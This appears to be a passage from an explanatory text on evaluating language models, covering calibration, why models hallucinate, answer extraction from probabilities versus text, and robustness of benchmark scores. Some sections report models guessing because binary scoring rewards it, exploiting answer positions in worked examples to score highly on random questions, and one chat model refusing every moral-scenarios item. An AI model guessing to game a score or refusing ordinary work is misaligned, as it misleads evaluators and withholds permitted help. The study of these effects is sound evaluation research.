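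Calibration is a more modest requirement. It asks whether answers with a probability of 0.75 are right about 75 per cent of the time. Giovannotti and Gammerman (2024), in *Calibrated Large Language Models for Binary Question Answering*, describe the standard way to measure it. The evaluator sorts answers into bins by probability, finds the gap in each bin between the average probability and the share of answers that were right, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. The result is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Here is an invented model's record on 100 questions:

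| Average probability | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 40 | 30 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| 0.75 | 40 | 28 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 0.55 | 20 | 11 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.10, all of it from answers in which the model was overconfident. A model can have a low ECE without being knowledgeable. For example, a forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be rainy.

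### The argument that calibrated models make things up

In this literature, a hallucination is a plausible but false statement. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, argue that good prediction leads to hallucination even if the training text contains no mistakes. Their example is a sentence saying that a named woman had a tuna sandwich at a certain café last Tuesday. People write many sentences of this kind, so a model that predicts text well has to give them some probability. If the model makes up such a sentence, the sentence will almost certainly be false.

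Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the argument to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". It has four premises:

1. Every plausible string is either valid, which here just means free of error, or an error.
2. Generating valid strings is at least as hard as telling valid strings from errors.
3. Pretraining produces a calibrated model, in a sense the argument has to define.
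4. Some facts follow no pattern, and the share of them that training text mentions exactly once estimates how much the model has not seen.

They conclude that a pretrained model's error rate on such facts is at least roughly the share of those facts that appear only once in the training text. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong.

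Sorting strings into valid ones and errors works for a birthday but less well for a biography, because a biography with one wrong date counts as an error just like one full of inventions. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and also that some questions depend on what the asker meant. They assume that the training text is free of errors, which makes their result more striking, since real text contains mistakes that a model can copy.

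The link between generating and classifying is the mathematical core. Kalai and colleagues turn a model into a classifier that accepts a string if the model's probability for it is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. They test it on a mixture of half training text and half errors picked at random. If |V| is the number of valid strings, then

generation error ≥ 2 × classification error − |V|/|E| − δ

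where δ is the difference between how often the model generates strings above the cut-off and how often such strings occur in the training text.

The proof starts from the fact that twice the classification error equals the share of errors the classifier accepts plus the share of training text it rejects. Each accepted error has a probability above the cut-off of 1/|E|, so if the classifier accepts a tenth of all errors, the model generates those errors at least a tenth of the time. The model generates rejected strings as often as they occur in training, to within δ. The total probability of generating a rejected string that is valid is at most |V|/|E|, because there are only |V| valid strings and each rejected one has a probability of no more than 1/|E|. The other rejected strings the model generates must be errors.

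The premise holds, but in a narrower sense than "generating is harder than checking" suggests, because the classifier uses only the model's own probabilities. A program with access to a birth register could check birthdays easily, but we would learn nothing about the model from that. The bound also depends heavily on δ. A model that always writes "I don't know" makes no errors but is a very poor classifier, which the bound allows because the model's δ is close to 1.

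Kalai and colleagues expect δ to be small after pretraining. If a model generated strings above the cut-off too often or too rarely, scaling all their probabilities down or up would reduce the training loss. A model that has reached a minimum of the loss, and is flexible enough to make that adjustment, cannot reduce its loss this way. A small δ is therefore likely for a large pretrained model, but not guaranteed for any particular one.

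δ is different from the calibration error (ECE) in the table above. A system that answered only from a small database of checked facts, and otherwise said "I don't know", would have an ECE of zero because its confident answers would always be right. Its δ would be large because ordinary text contains many facts missing from the database. "Calibrated models must hallucinate" therefore means that a model can't reproduce the distribution of human text without inventing facts, not that a model with trustworthy confidence has to invent them.

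### Facts that appear once

The last premise relies on an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. If someone has caught 100 butterflies, and 20 of them are the only one of their species in the catch, the chance that the next butterfly will be a new species is about 20 per cent. By the same reasoning, if 20 per cent of the birthday statements in a body of text are about people whose birthday appears only once, about 20 per cent of further statements would give a birthday the model has not seen. A calibrated model assigns about that much probability to unseen birthdays. Since it has no information about which dates are right, and each person has 364 wrong ones, nearly all of that probability goes to errors.

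The exact bound subtracts several terms from the share seen once, s. With N training examples, and with a probability of at least 99 per cent,

error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. For birthdays 2/|E| is about 0.005. The next term depends on the amount of data. With a million examples it is about 0.12, so a share of 20 per cent guarantees an error rate of only about 7.7 per cent, even if δ is zero. With 100 million examples the guarantee rises to about 18 per cent.

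This bound requires facts that follow no pattern, so it doesn't apply to arithmetic, where a model can learn the rule, or to the lunches of people who eat the same thing every day. It also doesn't cover facts that appear many times. Kalai and Vempala note that these probably include the titles of books and articles, because authors and indexes repeat them so widely. Yet invented references are among the best-known hallucinations, and lawyers have paid fines for citing cases that did not exist. The bound doesn't explain these errors, so they must have another cause, such as a network too small to store all its training data.

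The bound also concerns text sampled from the model's own probabilities, but evaluators often generate answers in other ways. Suppose a model is asked about an obscure birthday and gives "I don't know" a probability of 0.10, spreading the other 0.90 evenly over 365 dates, about 0.0025 each. Sampling produces a date nine times in ten, and the date is almost always wrong. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, would produce "I don't know" every time if each answer were a single token.

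Post-training can likewise teach a model to abstain. Kalai and colleagues say hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have had only pretraining. Nearly all the models people use have had post-training, so the lower bound can't explain why they still make things up. Kalai and colleagues explain that by the way evaluators mark answers.

### When guessing pays

Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model's best guess has probability p of being right, guessing scores p points on average, while abstaining scores 0. Guessing is therefore better whenever p is above zero, even if p is 1/365.

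Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. On the other 40, one model abstains and the other guesses, with a one-in-four chance of being right each time. The guesser's expected score is 70, compared with 60 for the model that abstains, and its expected 30 wrong answers aren't penalized. An evaluator who reads the score as a measure of knowledge would rank the guesser higher, even though both models know the same amount.

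Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty for wrong answers, set by a confidence threshold t that the instructions state openly. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). Answering then pays on average if

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0

Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) − t(1 − p) > 0, which simplifies to p > t. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 and 9 points at 0.9. The paper gives 2 points for 0.75, but this is a mistake, because a penalty of 2 makes guessing worthwhile when confidence is above two-thirds. With a threshold of 0.75, the model that abstains still gets 60 points, while the guesser drops to 70 − 30 × 3 = −20.

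Several school and university entrance exams have used penalties like this. Stating the threshold matters because people will disagree about how heavily to penalise a wrong answer, and an unstated penalty favours whichever model happens to match the marker's view. When the threshold t is stated, one model can do best at every setting by abstaining whenever its chance of being right is below t, provided it can estimate that chance reasonably well.

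The arithmetic is hard to dispute. The further claim that such marking is why hallucinations persist depends on developers tuning their models to do well on popular benchmarks. Kalai and colleagues examined ten prominent benchmarks and found that nine mark answers as right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" may score below a decent answer that contains a made-up detail. These findings show that the incentive exists, but measuring its effect would take an experiment that trained similar models under different marking schemes.

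### What post-training does to calibration

The best-known measurement of a language model's calibration dates from 2023, when OpenAI published charts for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. After pretraining, the probabilities the model gave its answers closely matched how often those answers were correct, but the match was much weaker after reinforcement learning.

Newer measurements on open models show a similar pattern. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five base models of 7 to 14 billion parameters with their post-trained versions on 22,267 factual questions. After post-training, expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.018 to 0.262 for LLaMA-3.1-8B and from 0.042 to 0.400 for Qwen3-8B. Wrong answers with a probability of 0.95 or more became 10 to 35 times as common. For Qwen3-8B, they rose from 50 to 1,768, or from 0.2 to 7.9 per cent of all questions.

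The chat format might explain why near-certain errors are more common in post-trained models than in base models. To test this, Huang and colleagues gave both kinds of model the same bare prompts, and near-certain errors were still 4 to 14 times as common in the post-trained models. Padding could also contribute, because their measure of confidence is the geometric mean of the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer. If a name has a probability of 0.5 and 19 surrounding tokens have 0.99 each, the average is about 0.96, and the answer counts as near-certain. But padding is unlikely to account for the whole effect. When Huang and colleagues drew further samples for questions with near-certain errors, the post-trained models gave the same false answer in 68 per cent of cases.

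A model's calibration seems to depend on how it was trained. Pretraining and supervised training on example answers both reward a model for giving each token its true probability. Reinforcement learning on right answers does not, nor does training on people's preferences, which may even favour confident answers. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares models at different stages of training, grouping answers by meaning so that different wordings count together. In that comparison, a model trained directly on preferences was badly calibrated, while its base model and a version with only supervised training did better.

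Further training can restore some of the lost calibration. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) starts with a version of Qwen3-4B already trained with reinforcement learning. Further supervised training lowered its average ECE to 0.034, whereas more reinforcement learning left it at 0.135, only slightly below its starting value. *CALIBER* (2026) includes calibration in the reward and reports low calibration errors for models with 7 and 30 billion parameters. Poor calibration thus results from what developers choose to reward, and *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that developers neglect calibration because benchmarks seldom measure it.

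Even a base model's calibration depends on how it answers. On mathematics problems, the base models in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* were well calibrated when they had to answer immediately, but underconfident when they wrote out their reasoning first, meaning they were right more often than their probabilities implied.

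## Taking the answer from the probabilities or from the text

Before measuring how often a model is right, an evaluator has to decide what the model answered. Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small chat model that Meta released in 2023, can give "C" the highest probability of the four option labels on a multiple-choice question and then write a response that picks A. The evaluator would record C if they used the probabilities and A if they used the text.

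People who use a model see only its text, so conclusions about use should normally rest on the text. A linguist who wants to know what a model has learned about English may do better with the probabilities. Each method also introduces its own errors, some large enough to change what a score means.

### From the question to a recorded answer

In first-token label scoring, the evaluator gives the model the question, the labeled options and the word "Answer:". The model computes probabilities for the next token, and the evaluator compares only those of the labels. Suppose "Sure" has a probability of 0.90, "C" 0.04, "A" 0.03, and "B" and "D" 0.01 each. The evaluator records C, although the model would start its response with "Sure" nine times in ten and might then choose A.

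Full-option scoring, the method behind Rule 1, adds up the log probabilities of the tokens in each option's text instead of comparing the probabilities of the labels. The prompt usually doesn't list the options together, so the model cannot compare them.

Length normalisation, which divides the sum of an option's token log probabilities by its length, can favour long options. If a two-token option has token probabilities of 0.1 and 0.5, its average log probability is −1.50. Adding two predictable tokens with a probability of 0.9 each raises the average to −0.80, even if they add nothing to the meaning.

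This happens on real benchmarks such as HellaSwag, where a model picks which of four endings fits the start of a scene or a set of instructions. In *What the HellaSwag?*, Chizhov, Nee and colleagues (2025) scored Llama 3.2 1B by average log probability. The model was right on 72 per cent of items where the correct ending was the longest, and on 59 per cent of items where a wrong ending was the longest.

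In the remaining method, extraction, the evaluator lets the model write freely, then looks for its choice in the text. A pattern-matching program can search for phrases such as "the correct answer is B", or another language model can read the response and name the option. Extraction suits models that reason before they answer, because their first token only begins the reasoning.

### Synonyms that split the probability

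Full-option scoring also has a problem that Ari Holtzman and colleagues named surface form competition in 2021. A model assigns probability to strings, so different wordings of the same answer split the probability between them.

Suppose the question is "Which piece of furniture can three people sit on?" and the options are "settee" and "armchair". A model gives "sofa" a probability of 0.55, "couch" 0.20, "settee" 0.03 and "armchair" 0.06. The three words with the right meaning have a total probability of 0.78, but the model gets no marks because "armchair" has a higher probability than "settee".

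Holtzman and colleagues proposed a correction like the one under Rule 1, dividing each option's probability by its probability after a short neutral prompt. If the probabilities after the neutral prompt are 0.00001 for "settee" and 0.00005 for "armchair", the ratios are 3,000 and 1,200, so "settee" is chosen. The correction accounts for "settee" being a rare word, but it doesn't restore the probability that the model gave to "sofa" and "couch". If the model had given "settee" a probability of only 0.005 after the question, the ratio for "settee" would have been 500 and "armchair" would still have been chosen.

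Labels avoid the competition because the model only has to choose between A and B. They also led many evaluators to score only the first token, which is a problem when a model doesn't begin its answer with a label.

### First tokens against written answers

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured how often first tokens and written answers disagree. They tested six open chat models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 academic subjects, and on 414 survey questions about public issues. They put each question to the models ten times with the options in different orders, and used trained classifiers to read the choice from the text. These are the MMLU results, in per cent:

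| Model | Questions with different answers | Accuracy from text | Accuracy from first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 51.4 | 41.0 | 34.9 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 35.3 | 47.6 | 40.2 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 13.2 | 55.6 | 53.9 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 | 15.1 | 52.0 | 51.2 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.2 | 10.2 | 53.6 | 53.2 |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 9.0 | 66.3 | 65.9 |

The two methods can have similar accuracy even when they often choose different answers. For the older Mistral model, they chose differently on 15.1 per cent of questions, but their accuracies differed by less than one percentage point because each was right on about as many of those questions as the other.

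On the survey questions, the mismatch between first-token and text answers reached 66.2 per cent for Llama-2-7B-Chat. Refusals explain a good part of it, since that model declined to answer up to 51.4 per cent of the time. First-token scoring can still record an opinion when the model refuses, if the label for an opinion is more probable than the label for "Refused". A researcher could then report a chatbot's views on gun control even though the chatbot would decline to give any when asked.

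Refusals can distort text scores too. Llama-2-7B-Chat refused every MMLU question in the subject "moral scenarios", so its text score on that subject was zero. This score is evidence about the model's safety training, but not about whether it can tell right from wrong in a short story.

Stricter instructions reduced the mismatch for most models, but an example answer could make it worse. When the prompt included a dummy question ending in "Answer: C", Llama-2-70B-Chat's most probable label was C about 85 per cent of the time, while its written answers were spread more evenly.

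Some of the mismatch between the two methods comes from looking for the label in the wrong place. *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports that Gemma-7B-Instruct, a chat model from Google, scored 30.2 per cent on MMLU when its answers were taken from first-token probabilities and 50.8 per cent when they were taken from its text. The model usually began by repeating the word "Answer:", so the label came later. Using the later token helped a little, but the written answers still changed less than the token-based ones when the options were reordered. Consistency is limited evidence of quality, though, because a model that always refuses a question is also consistent.

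According to the same study, first-token scoring made more sense for early base models because they followed instructions poorly. The chat models in both studies date from 2023 and early 2024, so their mismatch rates shouldn't be assumed to hold for newer models. A mismatch can still occur whenever a model writes something else before its answer.

### Finding the answer in the text

Extraction makes mistakes as well. Molfese and colleagues had people read 1,000 responses from eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and record which option each response chose. They then compared the human readings with three automatic methods. The scores below are Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, with 100 for perfect agreement:

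| Method | Free response | Step-by-step reasoning | Fixed answer format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern matching | 90.7 | 84.3 | 97.9 |
| First-token probabilities | 74.7 | not applicable | 94.1 |
| xFinder-Llama, a model trained to extract answers | 95.8 | 89.7 | 98.4 |
| A second person | 98.2 | 97.0 | 98.7 |

All the methods do well when the format is fixed, but a fixed format can lower the model's score. When xFinder was used to extract the answers, the models scored 1.7 percentage points higher on a corrected version of MMLU if they could respond freely, and 2.5 points higher on its science and mathematics questions. The evaluator therefore has to choose between making answers easy to extract and letting the model perform as well as it can.

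A model used to extract answers can miss contradictions in a response. Molfese and colleagues made 1,000 responses in which the reasoning supports one option and the last line names another. A careful reader would record no valid answer for these, but the extraction model xFinder-Llama did so for only 1.9 per cent.

They also gave xFinder-Llama responses that were deliberately written not to settle on any option. With one such wording, it still picked an option 58.9 per cent of the time, and 68.2 per cent of its picks were correct, against about 25 per cent for guessing. It was apparently answering the questions itself, and its correct picks would have counted towards the score of the model under test. The agreement figures suggest that the problem is much smaller on ordinary responses. It would matter most for a weak model that often fails to reach an answer.

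### Right answers without the question

Even a correctly recorded answer may come from clues in the options. In HellaSwag, the right endings come from existing text and an early language model wrote the wrong ones, so a model might find the right ending by picking the best-written one. Chizhov and colleagues tested this by removing the question and leaving only the endings. On average, 68 per cent of predictions stayed the same, and the figure ranged from 50 to 74 per cent across models and scoring methods. Replacing the question with "Lorem ipsum" filler text gave similar results.

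Their conclusion that the question plays no decisive role in about 68 per cent of cases goes too far, because the question and the quality of the writing can point to the same ending, and a model may use both. The accuracies are better evidence. When scored by probabilities, Qwen 2.5 32B was right on 84 per cent of items with the question and about 62 per cent without it. Guessing would give 25 per cent. The question clearly helped, but the model could get most of its score without reasoning about it.

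Scoring the models' written answers did not remove the problem. Qwen 2.5 32B's score rose to 92 per cent when it saw all four endings and wrote the number of its choice, but 70 per cent of its choices were still the same without the question. OLMo 2 32B depended on the question more when it wrote its answers. It kept 50 per cent of its choices without the question, compared with 74 per cent under probability scoring.

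Chizhov and colleagues released GoldenSwag, a cleaned subset that keeps 1,525 of the 10,042 items. The smaller models score below chance on it when they aren't shown the question. This is partly to be expected, because the filtering removed every item that at least seven of the ten tested models could answer without the question. A fairer check would use models that had no part in the filtering.

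Labels and worked examples can also reveal the answers. In *ABCD*, Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026) wrote 1,000 questions out of random words, each with four random options and a randomly chosen "right" answer. They showed the model five solved examples before each question and kept the right answer in the same position throughout each run, for instance always at C. Some models scored above 95 per cent. The written reasoning of GPT-OSS, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, referred openly to the answers in the examples.

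Choosing C after five answers of C is a sensible guess when there is no other information, and ordinary benchmarks don't put every right answer in the same position. The experiment still shows that a high score can come entirely from the format.

Nowak and colleagues suggest putting a dash before every option and asking for the answer's full text. A small program then picks the option closest in meaning, which allows for synonyms such as "sofa" and "settee". Several models fell to nearly 25 per cent on the random questions, though others stayed around 50. On five real benchmarks, the variance in accuracy when the right answer moved fell to about a third on average, but it hardly changed on MMLU-Pro. As they describe it, the program always returns one of the options, so it would presumably turn a refusal into a choice.

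### The case for reading probabilities

The evidence so far favours taking a chat model's answer from its text, at least for predicting how the model will behave in use. There is a good case for using the probabilities to study what a model has learned.

Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared two ways of testing the same knowledge. A direct test compares the probabilities the model gives to "are" and "is" as the next word after "The keys to the cabinet". In a prompted test, the researcher quotes the same fragment and asks the model which word is most likely to come next. Hu and Levy call the model's response a metalinguistic judgement, meaning a judgement about language. To give one, the model has to understand the question, apply what it has learned to the quoted words and report the result.

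Four experiments on six models from Google and OpenAI compared probabilities read directly from the model with its responses to prompts. The tasks were to predict the last word of a sentence, pick the more plausible of two words ("arrow" or "interview" after "The archer released the"), say whether a sentence is good English, and choose the better of two sentences. Direct probabilities did best in nearly all cases. The two measurements also agreed less as the task and the prompt moved further from next-word prediction.

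Part of the gap between the direct and prompted results on grammar came from comparing different tasks. The direct test always compared the two sentences of a minimal pair, whereas one of the prompted tests showed the model a single sentence. When the prompt showed both sentences, accuracy rose for every model that had been above chance. Hu and Levy conclude that failing a prompted test does not prove that a model lacks the relevant knowledge, which seems right.

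Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, asked whether this affects weak models more. They borrowed the idea of a task demand from research on children, where it means a difficulty in the test that is unrelated to the ability being tested. For example, a child may understand a story but fail a question about it because the question is too long to remember.

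They tested 13 open base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on easier and harder versions of four tasks. For three of the tasks, they measured the gap between versions in log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the model's accuracy. For example, if a small model gets 80 per cent on the easier version and 50 on the harder one, the gap is ln 4 − ln 1 ≈ 1.39. If a large model gets 95 and 90 per cent, it is ln 19 − ln 9 ≈ 0.75. For the fourth task, predicting the last word of a passage, they used the difference between the log probabilities that the model gave the right word in the two versions. The gap was smaller for larger models in all four tasks, and the trend was statistically significant in three. They also followed one 7-billion-parameter model on two of the tasks during its training, and it showed ability earlier on the easier versions.

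The evidence is uneven. Two of the tasks had one version in which the model chose an answer and another in which it wrote one. In one task, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, the chair costs $10 more than the coat, and the model must find the price of the coat. To pass the easier version, the model only has to give the correct answer, $1.50, a higher probability than the tempting $3. A model with no ability at all would pass about half the time, but would almost never write the right answer. Guessing alone could therefore create a large gap between small models' scores on the two versions.

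The comparisons between direct and prompted measurement avoid this problem. In the grammar task both versions offered two choices, and in the word-prediction task both measured the probability of the same word. The result for grammar only just reached significance (p = 0.046), so the strongest support comes from word prediction (p = 0.005).

### The dispute over grammar, and what competence means

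These measurements matter because linguists have drawn large conclusions from models' answers to prompts. In 2023 Vittoria Dentella and colleagues asked three models to judge whether sentences were grammatical. They reported low accuracy, unstable answers and a bias towards saying yes. Jennifer Hu and colleagues replied in 2024 by building minimal pairs from Dentella's materials and comparing the probabilities the models assigned to the sentences in each pair. They concluded that the models agree with human judgements on the main constructions.

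Both findings can be true. A bias towards "yes" counts against the claim that a model can judge sentences as people do. But it is little evidence about whether the model has learned which verb forms go with which subjects, because a biased model would give wrong judgements whether or not it had learned them. The remaining disagreement is about how to define the construct, specifically whether knowing a grammar includes being able to say that a sentence breaks it.

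Linguists commonly describe such cases using a distinction Noam Chomsky drew in the 1960s between competence, a speaker's underlying knowledge of a language, and performance, how the speaker uses it on a particular occasion. For example, someone who knows English may still say "the keys is on the table" when tired.

Hu and Levy suggest that, if the distinction between competence and performance applies to language models, string probabilities are the natural place to look for competence, and responses to prompts are performance. The linguist Roni Katzir rejects the distinction for these models. He argues that a person can recover from a slip with more time, but a model computes the same probabilities every time, so its failures are failures of competence. Hu and Levy point out that models do correct errors when they get examples or room to write out their reasoning. This answers the claim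 that more time doesn't help a model, though Katzir could still say that the examples taught it something new.

Their own proposal works better for grammar than for reasoning. In the pens problem, Model B gave "6" the highest probability when it had to answer at once, but reached 7 when it could write out its working. Its immediate probabilities didn't show what it could do. They too are a record of behaviour under one set of conditions, which happen to suit tests of grammar.

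Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, offer a definition that doesn't tie competence to one measurement. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour meets a standard of success on a task, and competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. They describe three kinds of factor that can make a competent model fail:

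- Task demands, such as having to give an explicit judgement in a test of grammar.
- Limits on computation, such as having to answer without any intermediate steps.
- Interference from another process in the network. Small networks trained on modular addition, which is arithmetic that wraps round like the hours on a clock, can form a general method for adding while memorised answers still spoil their results on new sums.

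A task demand excuses a model's failure only if it lowers performance and is conceptually independent of the ability being tested. Millière and Rathkopf think the demand for an explicit judgement meets both conditions if that ability is sensitivity to grammar. Dentella's side could accept the two conditions but dispute that explicit judgement is independent of sensitivity to grammar.

### Can any failure be excused?

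One worry is that a model's defender could always blame a failure on another demand of the test. If every failure can be excused this way, no test can show that the model lacks an ability, and the claim that it has the ability becomes empty.

Taylor Webb and colleagues found that language models did well on puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, and the models did much worse. They took this as evidence against a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues argued that the models did worse because a shuffled alphabet forces them to count positions, which they do badly.

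A tester can check their excuse. If a model fails the puzzles because it can't count through the shuffled alphabet, it should also fail when simply asked for the letter two places after M in that alphabet. Giving it a table of which letter follows which should then raise its puzzle score. A rise from 30 to 85 per cent, for example, would support the excuse. The critics' case would be stronger if the score rose only to 32 per cent, or if the model could count all along.

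Millière and Rathkopf recommend looking inside the network as the most direct check on whether such a factor caused the failure. They also warn that a feature researchers can decode from a network may contribute little to what the network does. Behavioural checks are often more practical, and anyone can run them on a closed model.

A change that removes a task demand must not also reveal the answer. In Nowak and colleagues' experiment, solved examples raised scores even on random words, because the model could pick the answer by its position. The higher scores therefore didn't reveal hidden knowledge. Examples can also make a comparison fairer. Andrew Lampinen, a cognitive scientist, noticed that people had received training before a test of deeply nested sentences, while models had received none. With a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better. A tester can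 distinguish the two cases by changing irrelevant features of the examples and checking whether scores still improve.

"Ideal conditions" also need a limit, because a model that succeeds only when a prompt spells out each step may be following the prompt, in which case the ability is partly the prompt writer's. The best safeguard is to decide before the test which aids are acceptable and which skills belong to the construct. If a model still fails after the tester has removed the plausible obstacles one at a time, it is reasonable to conclude that the model lacks the ability, though there may be an obstacle nobody has thought of.

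Practical decisions often depend only on the model's written answers. A teacher who will ask a model whether pupils' sentences are correct needs to know how well it answers that question. If it says yes to nearly everything, it is a poor marker, even if it assigns higher probabilities to correct sentences than to incorrect ones.

### Where probability scoring is still possible

An evaluator's choice of method is limited by their access to the model. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, so an evaluator can compute the probability of any string and use every method described here.

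Commercial interfaces give less access to probabilities, and their owners can change what the interfaces return. Hu and Levy record that in 2023 OpenAI gave no token probabilities for its chat models and withdrew access to the probabilities of arbitrary tokens for an older-style model, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. An evaluator therefore has to check what an interface returns at the time of the test.

An interface that lists the few most probable tokens at each step of the model's own output may be enough for label scoring, as long as all the labels appear in the list. It isn't enough for full-option scoring or minimal pairs, which need the probability of text that the evaluator supplies.

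If an interface returns only text, an evaluator can estimate some probabilities by repeating the prompt. If a model answers "7" in 60 of 100 runs at a temperature of 1, its probability of answering "7" is about 0.60, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 0.50 to 0.70. This method is impractical for whole sentences. The 20-token sentence in the earlier example, with a log probability of −32, would appear about once in 80 trillion runs.

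Answer probabilities are harder to interpret for reasoning models, even when their weights are open. The probability of a label straight after the question measures the model without its usual reasoning, and the probability after one chain of thought mostly reflects the answer that chain reached. The evaluator can sample many chains and average the final probabilities. But if each chain ends with almost all the probability on one answer, the average probability of an answer will be close to the share of runs that give it, which anyone can count from the text.

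## Correctness when the questions change

A model that answers a question correctly may have remembered the answer or guessed it. Evaluators often check for this by changing the question, as a teacher might ask 7 × 9 after 7 × 8. A common view is that a model has an ability only if it keeps answering correctly across such changes. Evaluators can use this as a test once they specify which changes count.

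Let T be the set of changes. Under Rule 2, an item's score is the share of its altered versions that the model solves, and the model's robust accuracy is the average of these scores over the whole test. A model has the ability, relative to T, if its robust accuracy reaches a threshold the evaluator sets. A threshold of 100 per cent would usually be too strict, since people who can add still make mistakes.

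The choice of T should depend on the conclusion being drawn. Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that the scope of an inference determines which alternative questions are relevant to it. For example, a model that can't add twelve-digit numbers may still be able to add up a shopping receipt, so that failure matters little if the conclusion is only about receipts. If nobody fixes T in advance, critics and defenders of the model can add harder changes or drop them to suit their side.

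### Which changes should change the answer

The original pens problem had a school buying 40 pens in packs of 6, and the answer was 7 packs. Here are six ways to change it:

| Kind of change | Example | Right answer | Should the answer change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | Pens come six to a pack. How many packs cover an order of 40? | 7 | No |
| New numbers | The school needs 50 pens. | 9 | Usually |
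| Irrelevant addition | Three of the 40 pens have blue caps. | 7 | No |
| Counterfactual rule | All numbers are in base 9, so "40" means thirty-six. | 6 | Yes, if the rule affects it |
| Greater difficulty | The school also needs 25 pencils in packs of 4. How many packs in total? | 14 | Yes |
| Fresh item | How many 48-seat buses do 130 children need? | 3 | It has its own answer |

When a question is changed but the right answer should stay the same, a different response shows that something irrelevant influenced the model. If the right answer should change, someone has to work out a new answer key, and may get it wrong. Some new numbers also make poor tests because they leave the answer unchanged. For example, if pens come in packs of six and the original answer was 7 packs, a model that had memorised "7" would also pass a new question about a school that needs 41 pens.

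A drop in score counts more against a model when the questions were only reworded than when they were made harder, because almost anyone does worse on harder problems.

### When scores fall but rankings hold

The best-known experiment with fresh items is the re-creation of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs whose test images researchers competed for years to classify. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test set by the original procedure, with photographs from the same website and a similar period. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the order of the models hardly changed. The new scores closely followed a straight line:

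new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

A model that scored 80 per cent on the old images would score about 69 per cent on the new ones, and a model that scored 70 would score about 57.5. The old scores would have been good enough for picking the better model, but not for estimating how often a model makes mistakes.

Recht and colleagues split the change in error into three parts. If S and S′ are the old and new test sets, D and D′ the populations they come from, and L the error rate, then

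L(S) − L(S′) = [L(S) − L(D)] + [L(D) − L(D′)] + [L(D′) − L(S′)]

L(S) − L(D) covers adaptation to the old test set, L(D) − L(D′) covers differences between the two populations, and L(D′) − L(S′) covers chance in drawing the new images. With 10,000 new images, chance could change accuracy by about one percentage point in either direction. Adaptation is also an unlikely cause, because later models had more opportunity to adapt to the old test set but lost less accuracy on the new one. The remaining explanation is a difference between the populations, and Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder.

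They had tried to prevent this by matching the images on selection frequency, the share of human annotators who agreed that a label fitted. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found a flaw in the matching, which they explain with coins in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*. Suppose one pile holds rigged coins that always land heads and another holds fair coins. If someone flips every coin ten times and keeps only the fair coins that landed heads each time, the two sets have identical records, but the fair coins will average five heads in the next ten flips.

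The new photographs had a similar problem. They came from a pool with lower selection frequencies, so those that seemed to match the old images often did so because their measured frequencies were too high by chance. When Engstrom and colleagues measured again with 40 annotators per image, the selection frequency averaged 85.2 per cent for the old images and 80.7 for the new, so even a careful replication had produced a harder test. After they corrected for the bias, only 3.6 points, give or take 1.5, of the 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained.

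Freiesleben and Zezulka recommend using ImageNet to draw conclusions about how models rank, because the rankings also hold on several other image collections. But when the questions change, a ranking stays the same only if the models lose similar amounts of accuracy or the weaker ones lose more, and language models do not always follow that pattern.

### The early gaps in language models

In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did for GSM8K what Recht and colleagues had done for ImageNet. They had people write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from any language model. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, while the leading ones showed little or no drop. Losses that vary this much can change a ranking. A model that leads another by 5 points on GSM8K would fall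 3 points behind if it lost 8 points on the new problems and the other lost none.

Their checks on difficulty were unusually good. Fourteen people who had not written any of the problems solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems in 15 minutes, and 4.36 of the new ones. Others tried to pick the one new problem out of five and succeeded 21.8 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. The new problems therefore seem no harder than the old.

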